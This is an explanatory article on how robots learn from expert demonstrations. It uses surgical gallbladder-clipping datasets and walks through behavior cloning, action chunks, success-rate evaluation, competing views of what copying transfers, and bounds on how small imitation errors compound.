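# What demonstration-trained robots inherit from experts' intentions and what they miss

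## How a robot learns from demonstrations

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for teaching a robot a task by performing it for the robot instead of programming its movements by hand. In the common arrangement, described in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014), a person performs the task several times, and an algorithm uses those performances to derive a policy, which is a rule that maps what the robot perceives to what it does next. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot that carries a book to a sofa. The robot takes in new observations as it moves, so it can adjust its movements to the scene in front of it, whereas a replayed recording would repeat the same movements wherever the book lay.

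Learning from demonstrations suits skills that people have but cannot easily write down. Much current work on robot manipulation relies on it, and since the mid-2020s robots trained this way have performed parts of surgical operations on animal tissue.

### From the console to the training pairs

One well-documented set of demonstrations comes from gallbladder removal. In the critical phase of this operation, the surgeon uses small locking clips to close the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, then cuts both. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published about 20 hours of demonstrations of this phase in *ImitateCholec*, performed on 34 pig gallbladders, all ex vivo (outside a living body).

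The operator sits at a console, wears a headset that shows the view from a stereo endoscope, and steers two instruments of a da Vinci surgical robot with hand controllers. This remote steering is called teleoperation. Thirty times a second, the system stores the left and right endoscope images, an image from a small camera on each instrument, and a row of numbers for each arm. The numbers include the position of the instrument tip (three coordinates), its orientation (four numbers), the joint positions, and the opening angle of the jaws. For most of these, the file records both the current value and the target value set by the command.

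The recordings are short because the team divided the phase into 17 tasks, such as "place the first clip on the left tube" or "go back to the home position for a new clip", and repeated each task many times on the same tissue. One of the two operators made 12,303 standard demonstrations in 48,575 seconds, an average of about four seconds, or 118 time steps, each.

One such performance is a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions from start to finish. In the notation of Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, it reads

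$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_H, a_H, o_{H+1}),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the demonstrator took at that step, and $H$ is the number of steps. In the simplest form of training, the engineers cut every trajectory into pairs $(o_t, a_t)$ and pool them. A four-second clip placement becomes 118 small examples, each of which matches what the cameras and arm sensors registered at one instant with what the operator commanded at that instant. The order in which the instants came drops out.

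### What the training maximizes

Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded observation. Its objective fits on one line:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(o_t, a_t) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the pool of training pairs, and $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that a candidate policy $\pi$ assigns to the demonstrator's action given the paired observation. The logarithm lets the scores of separate pairs add up, and it penalizes a policy heavily for giving the demonstrated action a low probability. A policy that gives that action a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69 on the pair, while one that gives it 0.01 scores −4.6. The operator $\arg\max$ picks the policy with the highest total, and $\hat{\pi}$ denotes that policy.

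Robot actions are continuous, so in practice $\pi$ is a probability density. If the density is a bell curve of fixed width around one predicted action $\mu(o_t)$, then $\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ equals $-\|a_t - \mu(o_t)\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, where $\sigma$ is the curve's width, and training reduces the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions. A known weakness of this approach is that it averages demonstrations that differ. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a cup that some demonstrators grasp by the handle and others by the rim, where the average of the two grasps may fail to hold the cup. Many current policies therefore use diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it in steps into an action. These models can in principle learn both grasps, but Lazzati and colleagues saw little sign of such alternatives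 in the diffusion policies they trained.

The training objective has no term for the outcome, such as whether the clip held or the duct leaked. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents a software library for robot learning, counts this as a practical advantage because nobody has to design a numerical reward for success. The outcome does affect training indirectly, through the choice of recordings. Hansen and colleagues checked that every demonstration showed a complete, correct execution. But once a recording has passed the check, the objective gives no more weight to the instant when the jaws close on the duct than to an instant when they move through empty space.

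The pairs also leave out the reason for an action. The headset in the gallbladder recordings displayed a center line to show where the tubes should lie. One operator might shift the gallbladder to bring the tubes onto that line, and another might shift it to see the duct better. If the view and the hand movement are the same, both leave identical pairs. Some reasons also depend on hidden information, meaning anything the demonstrator acted on that is not in the policy's inputs. Inverse reinforcement learning, a separate family of methods, tries to infer the goal behind the behavior, but behavior cloning does not.

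The sum also covers only recorded pairs, so the objective constrains the policy only in the situations that occur in the training demonstrations, called the demonstrated states. Everywhere else, the policy's output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Gao and colleagues point out that low error on the recordings therefore does not guarantee success on the robot, whose small mistakes can carry it step by step away from the demonstrated states, a process known as compounding error. The standard gallbladder demonstrations cover a narrow range of states because the operators started from marked home positions and followed similar paths to the target. To widen that range, Hansen and colleagues added about 5,155 recovery demonstrations, which begin with an instrument in the wrong place and show how to correct its position.

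### Chunks, instructions and pretrained models

Most current policies predict a run of future actions from a single observation. In place of $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, the engineers train

$$\pi(a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+k-1} \mid o_t),$$

and the $k$ actions together are an action chunk. The robot executes all or part of the chunk without using a new observation, and then asks the policy for the next one. Gao and colleagues keep the predicted length and the executed length apart, because a policy may predict 20 steps and carry out only five before it takes in a new image. At 30 steps a second, a robot that executed whole chunks of 20 would consult its cameras about six times in a four-second task. Longer chunks tend to make for better-coordinated movement, but their later actions rest on an old picture of the scene.

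Human demonstrators act on what they saw a moment earlier. On a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, Lazzati and colleagues could predict a person's action better from the observation ten steps earlier than from the current one. Pairing each action with the image from the same instant therefore simplifies what the person was doing.

A policy can take an instruction as a further input, written $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g)$, where $g$ is a sentence or some other description of the task. In the gallbladder data, the instruction can come from the name of the folder that holds the recording. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, used these recordings to train a surgical system in which an upper policy issues instructions in words and a lower policy turns them into movement. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the upper policy produces a task instruction, a corrective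 instruction (for example, to move the right gripper away from the operator) and a flag that determines which of the two instructions reaches the lower policy.

Mathematically, $g$ is another input to the policy rather than the robot's goal, and training still scores only how well the predicted actions match the demonstrated ones. If the scene always makes the right task obvious, a policy can score well while its output barely depends on the instruction. *ManipScope* (2026), a diagnostic benchmark for instruction following in robot manipulation, starts from the problem that a single correct choice by the robot does not establish that the instruction determined it.

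*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-language-action model, or VLA, as a system that requires images and a natural-language instruction as inputs and directly generates control commands. This excludes systems that only choose among ready-made skills. The now standard design dates from Google DeepMind's RT-2. To build it, the company started with a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of internet data, and trained it further on a mixture of web tasks and robot recordings. Most users fine-tune a VLA of this kind on expert demonstrations of their own task.

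A policy trained from scratch on one task must learn everything from its recordings, including what a duct looks like. A VLA starts with a network that already relates words to images. This makes it harder to tell what the demonstrator passed on, since a VLA's ability to handle an object no demonstrator touched may come from the internet data.

### How robotics papers count success

Nearly all the evidence about trained policies comes as a success rate. An evaluator runs the policy $N$ times, marks each run $y_i = 1$ if it meets the stated conditions and $y_i = 0$ if it does not, and reports

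$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

*ManipScope* follows the usual practice of counting runs that hit the time limit as failures, so its success rate estimates the probability that the policy reaches a successful state within that limit.

Whether a trial succeeds then depends on the stated conditions, which can be strict. In one task from *FM-VLA* (2026), a robot must produce exactly the required number of audible clicks (one, two or three) and then open its gripper. The robot gets 18 trials, six for each number. Other criteria cover only the final state.

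A success rate also doesn't show how the robot performed the task. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for grading robot performances step by step, criticizes the measure for giving a smooth success the same score as one with repeated attempts and pauses, and for treating a failure near the last step like one near the first. Kim and colleagues report a success rate of 100 percent on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data. Their project page lists the number of corrective behaviors too, which is more informative about how the robot handles its own mistakes. Eight gallbladders is also a small sample, since a system with a true success rate of 69 percent would still succeed on all eight about one time in twenty.

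### Four things a copy could contain

A surgeon's skill at placing a clip has several parts, and a robot trained on the surgeon's demonstrations could acquire some without the others. An observer who sees the robot place a clip correctly may therefore credit it with more of the skill than it has. Chernova and Thomaz summarize a related distinction that psychologists make for children and animals. In mimicking, the learner copies actions without understanding their purpose. In emulation, it pursues the result it saw by its own means. In imitation proper, it reproduces the actions to achieve the same goal. For a robot that learns from an expert, it is useful to separate four parts of the skill: the motion, the reaction to deviations, the goal and the judgment.

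The motion is the path the instrument takes. The clip applier leaves its home position, approaches the bottom of the left tube, brings its jaws around it, squeezes, and returns for another clip. The second clip goes close to the first and the third goes at the top of the tube, which leaves room for the cut. The recordings capture this motion at 30 samples a second, and behavior cloning trains the policy to reproduce it.

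The project page for *SRT-H* shows the robot making two mistakes, overshooting with the applier and taking both tubes into its jaws. After each one, the upper policy issues a correction and the robot carries on. Reaction to deviations is this capacity to change the movement when the situation differs from the expected one. An expert's ordinary performance contains few examples of it beyond small adjustments, because an expert seldom misses by much. The operators therefore had to put the instruments in bad positions on purpose to record recovery demonstrations.

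The goal of clipping is a duct that stays shut. In an ordinary run, a robot pursuing that goal and a robot that has learned only the motion would behave the same way, so watching them wouldn't reveal the difference. If a clip went on in the right place but failed to lock, the first robot would check and place another clip, while the second would return to its home position on schedule. In the gallbladder recordings, most of the clips never sealed anything, because Hansen and colleagues spared the tissue by using clips with a disabled latch for all but the last repetition of each clipping task. In the cutting tasks, the operators placed the scissors around the tube without closing them until the final take, and the team later edited the jaw angle in the data to simulate the closing movement. This was a sensible way to teach the motion, and the training objective doesn't depend on whether a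 clip seals or the scissors cut.

Judgment covers deciding whether to clip at all, which tube is the duct, and when to stop or ask for help. Before clipping anything, surgeons clear away tissue until they reach the critical view of safety, in which the duct and artery are both plainly visible. In the gallbladder project, people did this dissection before the recordings began. They also set aside about 10 percent of the specimens because the anatomy was abnormal, for instance where the artery crossed the duct or branched. In these cases a surgeon would have to think hardest about what to clip. The operators were research assistants whom a surgical resident had trained for the purpose. Each recording begins after the decision to clip has been made, and none of the roughly 18,000 demonstrations shows a case in which the right action was not to clip.

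## Four views of what copying an expert transfers

In July 2025, Axel Krieger, a Johns Hopkins roboticist who worked on the gallbladder surgery system SRT-H, said the project moves the field from robots that execute particular surgical tasks "to robots that truly understand surgical procedures" (quoted in Danford, 2025, *Robot performs autonomous cholecystectomy using video training, voice feedback*). A robot that understood the procedure would have learned the goal and the judgment along with the motion, and many roboticists doubt that demonstrations can convey that much.

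Four views recur in the debate. The broad-data view is that demonstrations transfer an expert's competence if they are varied enough and include recoveries. The practice view is that copying gives the robot a start, but it must then act, make mistakes and receive corrections or rewards. The goal view is that the expert's motions are evidence of what the expert wanted, which the robot must infer or a person must state. The bounded-task view is that robots should use learned skills for narrow jobs, while engineered structure and a supervising human handle the judgment. Some of the people discussed below hold more than one of these views.

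### Broad data

In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Krieger describes training that ties "what the robot sees to what the robot should do". If this works, a robot can learn any response a surgeon makes to something visible, provided the recordings contain enough examples of it, and new procedures would mostly require new data. Krieger's team also needed demonstrations of how to recover from failures, so they had to guess in advance how the robot might fail. Krieger called this probably the most complex part of the work.

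Some evidence suggests that the system learned more than a memorized routine. When Kim and colleagues dyed the tissue red to simulate blood, an appearance absent from the training data, the system still performed well. This suggests that it is robust to changes in appearance. But understanding a procedure would also mean departing from the routine when it is wrong, and changing the tissue's color doesn't test that.

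Russ Tedrake of MIT makes the bolder claim that nobody may need to plan the recoveries at all. At the robotics conference ICRA in May 2025, he and Daniela Rus, also of MIT, argued in a formal debate that data will solve robotics and automation. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the debate as *Data will solve robotics and automation*, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes it. Tedrake's example was a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples, adjusting its grip to each apple's size and firmness. As the demonstrations increased and covered more tasks, the robot began to show recovery behaviors that engineers used to program by hand. Tedrake called this "what looks like common sense for dexterous tasks".

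A larger dataset also contains more of the demonstrators' mistakes and corrections, so the robot may have copied recoveries it had seen. Which explanation is correct matters when the robot faces a kind of problem that no demonstrator faced.

Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose robot models, reported in February 2026 on its work with Weave, whose robots fold laundry. It compared two versions of a model that went through the same kind of supervised fine-tuning, but only one had Weave's data in its pretraining. That version had 42 percent fewer episodes of repeated missed grasps per load of laundry and needed 50 percent fewer human interventions. Since the training method was the same, the data made the difference. The result doesn't show whether more data would eliminate the remaining interventions.

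Rus's laboratory addresses the problem of hidden information by recording more of it. Volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids while wearing sensors that capture eye gaze and fingertip pressure as well as movement. This would help with a surgeon's sense of how firmly the jaws hold the duct, but less with a surgeon's reason for not clipping yet, which might be a scan from the week before or a similar case that went badly. Krieger's team is working on adding scans, so that a robot could combine the position of a tumor on earlier images with the live video.

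### Practice after copying

In a November post introducing its model $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, Physical Intelligence (2025) writes that demonstrations alone easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but very rarely one that succeeds every time. The company compares the robot to a person who learns to assemble boxes by watching someone do it, then being coached on their own mistakes, then practicing.

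The theory behind this view predates the current models. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that a policy's actions determine what it observes next, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that, as a result, a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. For the 118 steps of an average gallbladder recording and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 14 mistakes. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be about 0.1.

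In their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the robot runs its current policy, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the robot reaches, and the engineers add these pairs to the training data and train again. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the robot's own behavior produces, so the engineers don't have to imagine its mistakes as Krieger's team did. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, makes a practical case for this approach: even in modest problems, nobody can record demonstrations for every possible situation, so corrections should go to the ones that matter most.

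Corrections also have limits. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) noted that the earlier interactive methods did not use information about the cost of actions, so a harmless departure from the expert's choice could count as much as a disastrous one. They extended the approach to take costs into account and to cover reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from rewards. Physical Intelligence adds that a human coach has to notice the right moment to step in. One of its robots struggled to insert a portafilter, the handled filter basket of an espresso machine, because it had gripped the part at the wrong angle much earlier. A coach may correct the insertion and miss the grip. The company therefore also trains a second model to predict how close the robot is to finishing, and uses changes in that prediction to identify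 which actions helped. It uses demonstrations to define new behaviors, coaching to refine the strategy, and the robot's own experience to perfect the execution.

Teams at the REAL-I Challenge at ICRA 2026 reached a similar conclusion after trying to do without practice. The challenge gave all teams the same demonstrations and barred them from collecting more. In *How to Better Train VLAs*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that scores were generally lowest on a task with soft parcels. A parcel would slip or stop halfway through a flip and end up in a position that was rare in the demonstrations, and the policy's next actions tended to make things worse. They recommend better recovery data, DAgger-style corrections, or reinforcement learning after the initial training.

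The winning team's handling of its data is a problem for the idea that ordinary recordings will supply enough examples of recovery. The team had roughly 100 recordings from the final venue and dropped the longest and shortest 5 percent. The long recordings contained recoveries, but the hesitation and bad moves that came first took up more of the recording. The team judged that a policy trained on them would learn the mistakes more readily than the recoveries. It could run only a few robot trials a day to check such judgments, so this is more an experienced opinion than a measured effect. The gallbladder team's recovery demonstrations avoid this problem because they contain the recovery without the mistake.

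Defenders of plain copying have a theoretical reply. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training, so DAgger can't improve on behavior cloning in that case. DAgger's better guarantee depends on an expert who can recover quickly from the robot's mistakes. In surgery, whether the expert can do so varies from moment to moment. A surgeon can easily bring back a clip applier that has overshot, but can't undo a cut through the wrong tube.

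### The goal behind the motions

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is the classic statement of the goal view. It assumes that observed behavior is optimal and tries to infer the reward function that the behavior serves. A reward function is a numerical score for how good or bad actions and situations are. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's central claim that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ...".

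In the gallbladder case, many of the movements a policy has learned become wrong if the surgeon switches to a longer instrument or the duct lies behind the artery instead of beside it. The aim is still a duct that stays shut, and a robot that had this aim and some means of planning could work out new movements. More recordings would help only if they happened to include the new instrument or anatomy.

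*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, formalizes the same idea as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive rewards according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. In this game, a demonstration gives the robot information about the reward it is supposed to maximize, and repeating the demonstration may not be the best way to use that information.

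Experts also fail to do what they intend. Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, consider a person who teaches a robot arm to play air hockey and sometimes misses the puck. A robot that copies faithfully will learn to miss sometimes. They write the recorded action as

$$a = a^* + \epsilon,$$

where $a^*$ is the action the person meant to show and $\epsilon$ here stands for the person's error. Their method, Counter-BC, lets each recorded action stand for all actions within a radius $\Delta$ of it, and then looks for a simple, consistent policy that stays inside those ranges. The engineers choose a small $\Delta$ for expert teachers, whose actions deserve close copying, and a larger one for beginners. In tests that included data from 20 human demonstrators, Sagheb and Losey found that robots could learn better policies this way than by matching the recorded actions.

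Counter-BC recovers less than Ng and Russell had in mind. It estimates the intended action, but the robot still has no representation of the outcome the action was for. The method also assumes that all the teachers are trying to show the same task. If they share a bad habit, the habit is already consistent, so nothing in the search for a simple policy favors removing it. Inferring an outcome is also difficult, because many reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. Ng and Russell began their analysis by describing all such functions.

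A person could instead state the goal. Physical Intelligence argued in December 2025 that this achieves little by itself. Verbal instructions for playing the violin are hardly "more than a starting point" for a student, and a robot that can't yet hold a knife can't connect the words to anything. This is a good argument against teaching a skill by description, but a stated goal can also be used to check whether the robot succeeded. The company's own training relies on such a goal, because a robot can't learn from the outcome of making espresso until someone has decided what counts as a finished espresso.

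### Bounded tasks under supervision

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of remotely steered robot demonstrations reported by August 2025 contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had spent most of a year collecting. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset of comparable size would take 100,000 years. Goldberg thinks that simulation and internet video can't yet supply the missing data for manipulation, because tiny errors in contact and friction determine whether a grasp holds. Goldberg and Euchner return to the argument in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (2026).

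Goldberg proposes putting robots to work now by combining learned components with conventional engineering. The conventional part consists of separate modules, based on geometry and physics, that engineers can test, repair and replace one at a time. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, sorts packages this way. Its machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person fixes the problem. Over four years, the machines have handled more than 100 million packages and produced 22 years' worth of robot data, which improves the next version.

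The 100,000-year figure is rough. It assumes that robots need as much data as language models do and that collection won't speed up, and it concerns general-purpose robots. SRT-H learned to clip and cut from about 20 hours of recordings, so the data gap is hardly an argument against learning one surgical step from demonstrations, though it is a reason not to expect broad competence soon. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually overtake engineered systems and disagrees with Tedrake largely about timing. Asked about predictions that robots would outperform human surgeons within five years, Goldberg told The Robot Report in *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that progress would not be that quick.

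Others on this side raise objections that more data wouldn't resolve. In the ICRA debate, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned of "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Kaelbling argued that someone who has only seen a system succeed doesn't know why it succeeds, and so can't say when it will stop. This is a serious worry in surgery, where a failure may injure the patient before anyone can learn from it.

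Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, approaches the problem through testing. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports a November 2026 talk in which Unberath compared two kinds of machine. Some existing systems for eye surgery and orthopedics carry out a precisely specified plan, so an evaluator can judge them largely by accuracy and repeatability. A system that chooses its next action must also handle the range of anatomies, scenarios and rooms it will encounter. "The way how you think about safety of such a system changes dramatically," Unberath said. Unberath's group runs many variations in a digital copy of an operating room before moving to a physical one. Unberath also discussed where to begin with supervised automation. Narrow tasks fit this approach because they leave fewer conditions to test.

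*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) studies suture following, in which an assistant manages the loose thread while the surgeon sews. The task is about the right size for imitation learning, since the surgeon decides where each stitch goes and the robot only has to keep up. The study concludes that such assistance is a feasible and clinically meaningful target for imitation learning, but does not claim that the robot could take over the sewing.

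### Common ground

Much of what these four views claim is compatible. Krieger, whose remark about understanding is the strongest statement of the broad-data view, was asked on *Science Friday* whether the robot would work with or without a surgeon's oversight, and replied, "Always surgeon supervision." Krieger expects surgical autonomy to arrive the way brake assist and park assist arrived in cars, perhaps with suction and holding tissue. SRT-H mixes the approaches. Its developers planned the recovery demonstrations, split the system into two levels, and refined the upper policy with a version of DAgger. They also want people to be able to correct it by speaking.

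Physical Intelligence likewise reports gains from both practice and more data, and sees no conflict between them. Tedrake said after the debate that "we'll probably need both data and models", and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech, another participant, recommended a hybrid. An engineer could reasonably start with broad demonstrations, add corrections, define success explicitly and keep a surgeon in charge.

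The views lead to different predictions about what happens when one of these ingredients is missing. If broad data are enough, a policy trained only on demonstrations should cope with new mistakes once the demonstrations are numerous and varied. If the robot needs the goal, the policy should keep failing wherever the usual motion no longer produces the usual result, however many demonstrations it has. The table lists each view's predictions. Few of the people quoted above have addressed all six questions, so some entries extend their arguments.

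| Question | Broad data | Practice | Goal | Bounded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do small errors grow? | Little, once the data include enough recoveries | Yes, until the robot trains on situations it reaches itself | Yes for copied motions; a robot with the right goal can replan | Yes, but short tasks and tested modules limit the harm |
| Does hidden information matter? | Less as sensors record more | Corrections and outcomes make up for part of it | Yes; ignoring it leads to the wrong inferred goal | Yes; engineers or the supervisor must supply it |
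| Does the robot rely on spurious cues? | Less as the recordings vary more | Until failures in practice expose them | Less if it tracks the intended outcome | Often enough to require tests across many conditions |
| Can it recover? | Yes, from recovery demonstrations or sheer scale | Reliably only after correction or rewarded practice | Yes, if it can check the outcome and try another way | From small slips; a person handles the rest |
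| Does it pursue the goal? | In effect, after enough varied successes | To the extent that the reward captures the goal | Only if it infers the goal or a person states it | Within the limits that engineers set for the task |
| Does it acquire judgment? | Yes, if the demonstrations include the decisions | Where feedback covers the decisions | Only if it learns what the expert was weighing | No; judgment stays with the supervising human |

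## Whether small copying errors must grow

The practice view rests on the quadratic bound of Ross and Bagnell, which follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a policy picks a wrong action with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, as long as the robot is in a demonstrated state. A step on the expert's course costs nothing and a step off it costs 1. The probability that the robot has made its first mistake by step $t$ is then at most $t\epsilon$. After that mistake the training objective no longer constrains the policy, so in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. Over $T$ steps, the expected cost is at most

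$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\epsilon = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon T^2.$$

Take $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 500$, which is about 17 seconds at 30 steps a second. The bound $\epsilon T^2$ is 250 steps. If mistakes occur independently and the robot never gets back on course, the exact average is

$$T - \frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^T\right] \approx 107.$$

About 61 percent of runs contain no mistake, and the others spend an average of 271 steps off course. A robot that recovers at once spends only $\epsilon T = 0.5$ steps off course on average, and one that needs ten steps to recover spends about 5. Doubling the task to 1,000 steps raises the average from 107 to 368 for the robot that can't recover, but only from 0.5 to 1 for the one that recovers at once. The quadratic growth therefore depends on the assumption that the robot can't recover. A robot with the same error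 rate that recovers quickly would spend few extra steps off course on a longer task.

The same arithmetic applies to whole subtasks, and the gallbladder phase has 17. If each succeeds 99 percent of the time and one failure spoils the operation, all 17 succeed $0.99^{17}$, or 84 percent, of the time. At 95 percent each, all 17 succeed 42 percent of the time. To complete the phase 95 times in 100, a robot would need a success rate of 99.7 percent on each subtask. The gallbladder system succeeded in all eight of its attempts. At 95 percent per subtask, that would happen only about one time in a thousand, so the system's true rate per subtask is probably higher. That rate counts a subtask as a success even if the robot had to correct itself to finish it.

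Dividing a task into pieces helps if each piece starts from a good position. Over five 100-step tasks with a fresh start each time, the robot that doesn't recover would be off course for about 24 steps in total, compared with 107 for one 500-step task. This is a good argument for the bounded-task view. The gallbladder robot gets part of this benefit by returning to its home position between clips, although a badly placed clip stays where it is.

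### When length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for a large class of problems. They agree that Ross and Bagnell's inequality is tight, since a task with three states can reach it. But the usual argument loses information by combining that inequality with a separate estimate of how well a policy learns from $n$ demonstrations.

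Their analysis looks at whole trajectories instead of separate steps. Imagine a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's own, and discrete actions, such as moves in a board game. If a deterministic candidate disagrees with even one recorded action, it gives that action a probability of zero and its log score is minus infinity, so training discards it. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction $p$ of all trajectories survives $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$. With enough demonstrations, only candidates with a small $p$ are left, however long the trajectories are. The resulting bound, up to a constant factor, is

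$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward of the expert $\pi^\star$ or the learned policy $\hat\pi$, $R$ is the most reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and a reward of 1 for success, the right-hand side is 0.014, whether a run lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

The result requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates and the total reward to have a fixed range. If the robot can earn up to 1 at every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows in proportion to the task's length. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, because separate parameters for each step bring back another factor of $T$. The guarantees are weaker for experts whose actions are partly random.

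Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training policies to copy an expert trained by reinforcement learning, then varying the length of the task. In the Atari game BeamRider and in Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the gap between copy and expert did not widen as the task got longer. Walker2d has continuous actions, so longer tasks can be harmless with continuous actions too.

They also measure how recoverable mistakes are with $\mu$, the most future reward a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterward. When $\mu$ is close to $R$, as with an irreversible cut, DAgger's guarantee no longer improves on the quadratic bound.

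### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A surgical instrument's commands are positions and angles that vary continuously, so a policy that sends 12.01 millimeters where the surgeon sent 12.00 has, strictly speaking, chosen a different action. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that continuous actions undermine the earlier guarantees. In their example, a learner can estimate a smooth curve from $n$ noiseless points to within about $1/n$, yet its expected rate of exact mismatches is still 1. With $\epsilon = 1$, the quadratic bound is useless. Engineers could sort the commands into small bins and count wrong bins instead, but the remaining rounding error can also grow.

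With continuous actions, the effect of a small deviation depends on whether it grows or shrinks over later steps. If it grows by 5 percent a step, it doubles about every 14 steps, and a deviation of 0.1 millimeters becomes 32 millimeters over the 118 steps of an average gallbladder recording. If deviations instead shrank by 5 percent a step, a fresh error of 0.1 millimeters at every step would never add up to more than 2 millimeters. The policy's error on the recordings could be identical in both cases.

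Engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die away, and one might expect copying to be safe in such a system. Simchowitz and colleagues construct stable systems in which it isn't. Their proof relies on a pair of systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. A simplified version tracks one number, the deviation $x_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = \xi \rho\, x_t + u_t, \qquad \rho > 1,$$

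where $u_t$ is the policy's command and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, but the learner doesn't know which. Close to $x = 0$, a smooth deterministic policy responds roughly in proportion to the deviation, so $u_t \approx k x_t$. The deviation is then multiplied by $k+\rho$ at each step if $\xi = +1$, and by $k-\rho$ if $\xi = -1$. Whatever $k$ is, one of these has a size of at least $\rho$. With $\rho = 1.05$, the choice $k = -1.05$ eliminates the deviation at once in the first case and more than doubles it at every step in the second. The choice $k = 0$ gives growth of 5 percent a step in both.

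This simplified system drifts by itself if nobody controls it. The full proof uses two systems, A and B, that are stable without any control and also stable under their experts. Each has a second coordinate, $y$. With the proof's one free parameter set to 0.2, the first coordinate changes as follows:

$$\text{A: } x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + 0.3\,y_t + u_t, \qquad \text{B: } x_{t+1} = -0.95\,x_t + 0.3\,y_t + u_t.$$

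Without control, A is stable because a growing $x$ drives $y$ down, which pushes $x$ back. In the demonstrations that start near the origin, $x$ is always zero, so they show only how the expert responds to $y$. That response is $u = -0.3y$ in both systems. A learner that copies it cancels the push that kept A stable. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $1.2 + a$ in A and by $-0.95 + a$ in B, where $a$ is the learner's own response to $x$, which can't be learned from these demonstrations. Deviations shrink in both systems only if both multipliers lie between −1 and 1, but the multipliers differ by 2.15, so no value of $a$ works. The best compromise, $a = -0.125$, makes deviations grow by 7.5 percent a step in both.

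The proof also needs something to start the deviation. In another part of the state space, the expert's action follows a complicated curve, which the learner can estimate only approximately from $n$ demonstrations. The remaining error moves $x$ slightly away from zero. For a policy that is smooth, reacts only to the current state and adds no noise or the same noise in every state, the error on the robot in the worst case is at least

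$$C \min\left\{1.05^{\,T} \epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{M L^2}\right\}.$$

Here $\epsilon_n$ is the scale of the error on the expert's own states, $C$ is a constant, $L$ limits how fast the policy's action can change with the state, and $M$ limits how fast that rate can change.

The bound applies however the learner arrived at the policy. It covers inverse reinforcement learning, as long as the robot doesn't interact further with the system, and it holds even if the learner knows the cost it should minimize. This weakens the goal view's claim that a robot with the right goal can replan, because in these systems the robot also needs to know how the system responds to its commands. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

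Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind. Ordinary behavior cloning produced rapidly growing errors. Over a single training run, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its performance on the system got worse. Random commands did better over time than any of the learned policies because the system damped their effects on its own. This example is extreme and was chosen to be hard, but it shows that a policy's behavior can get worse even as its prediction error falls.

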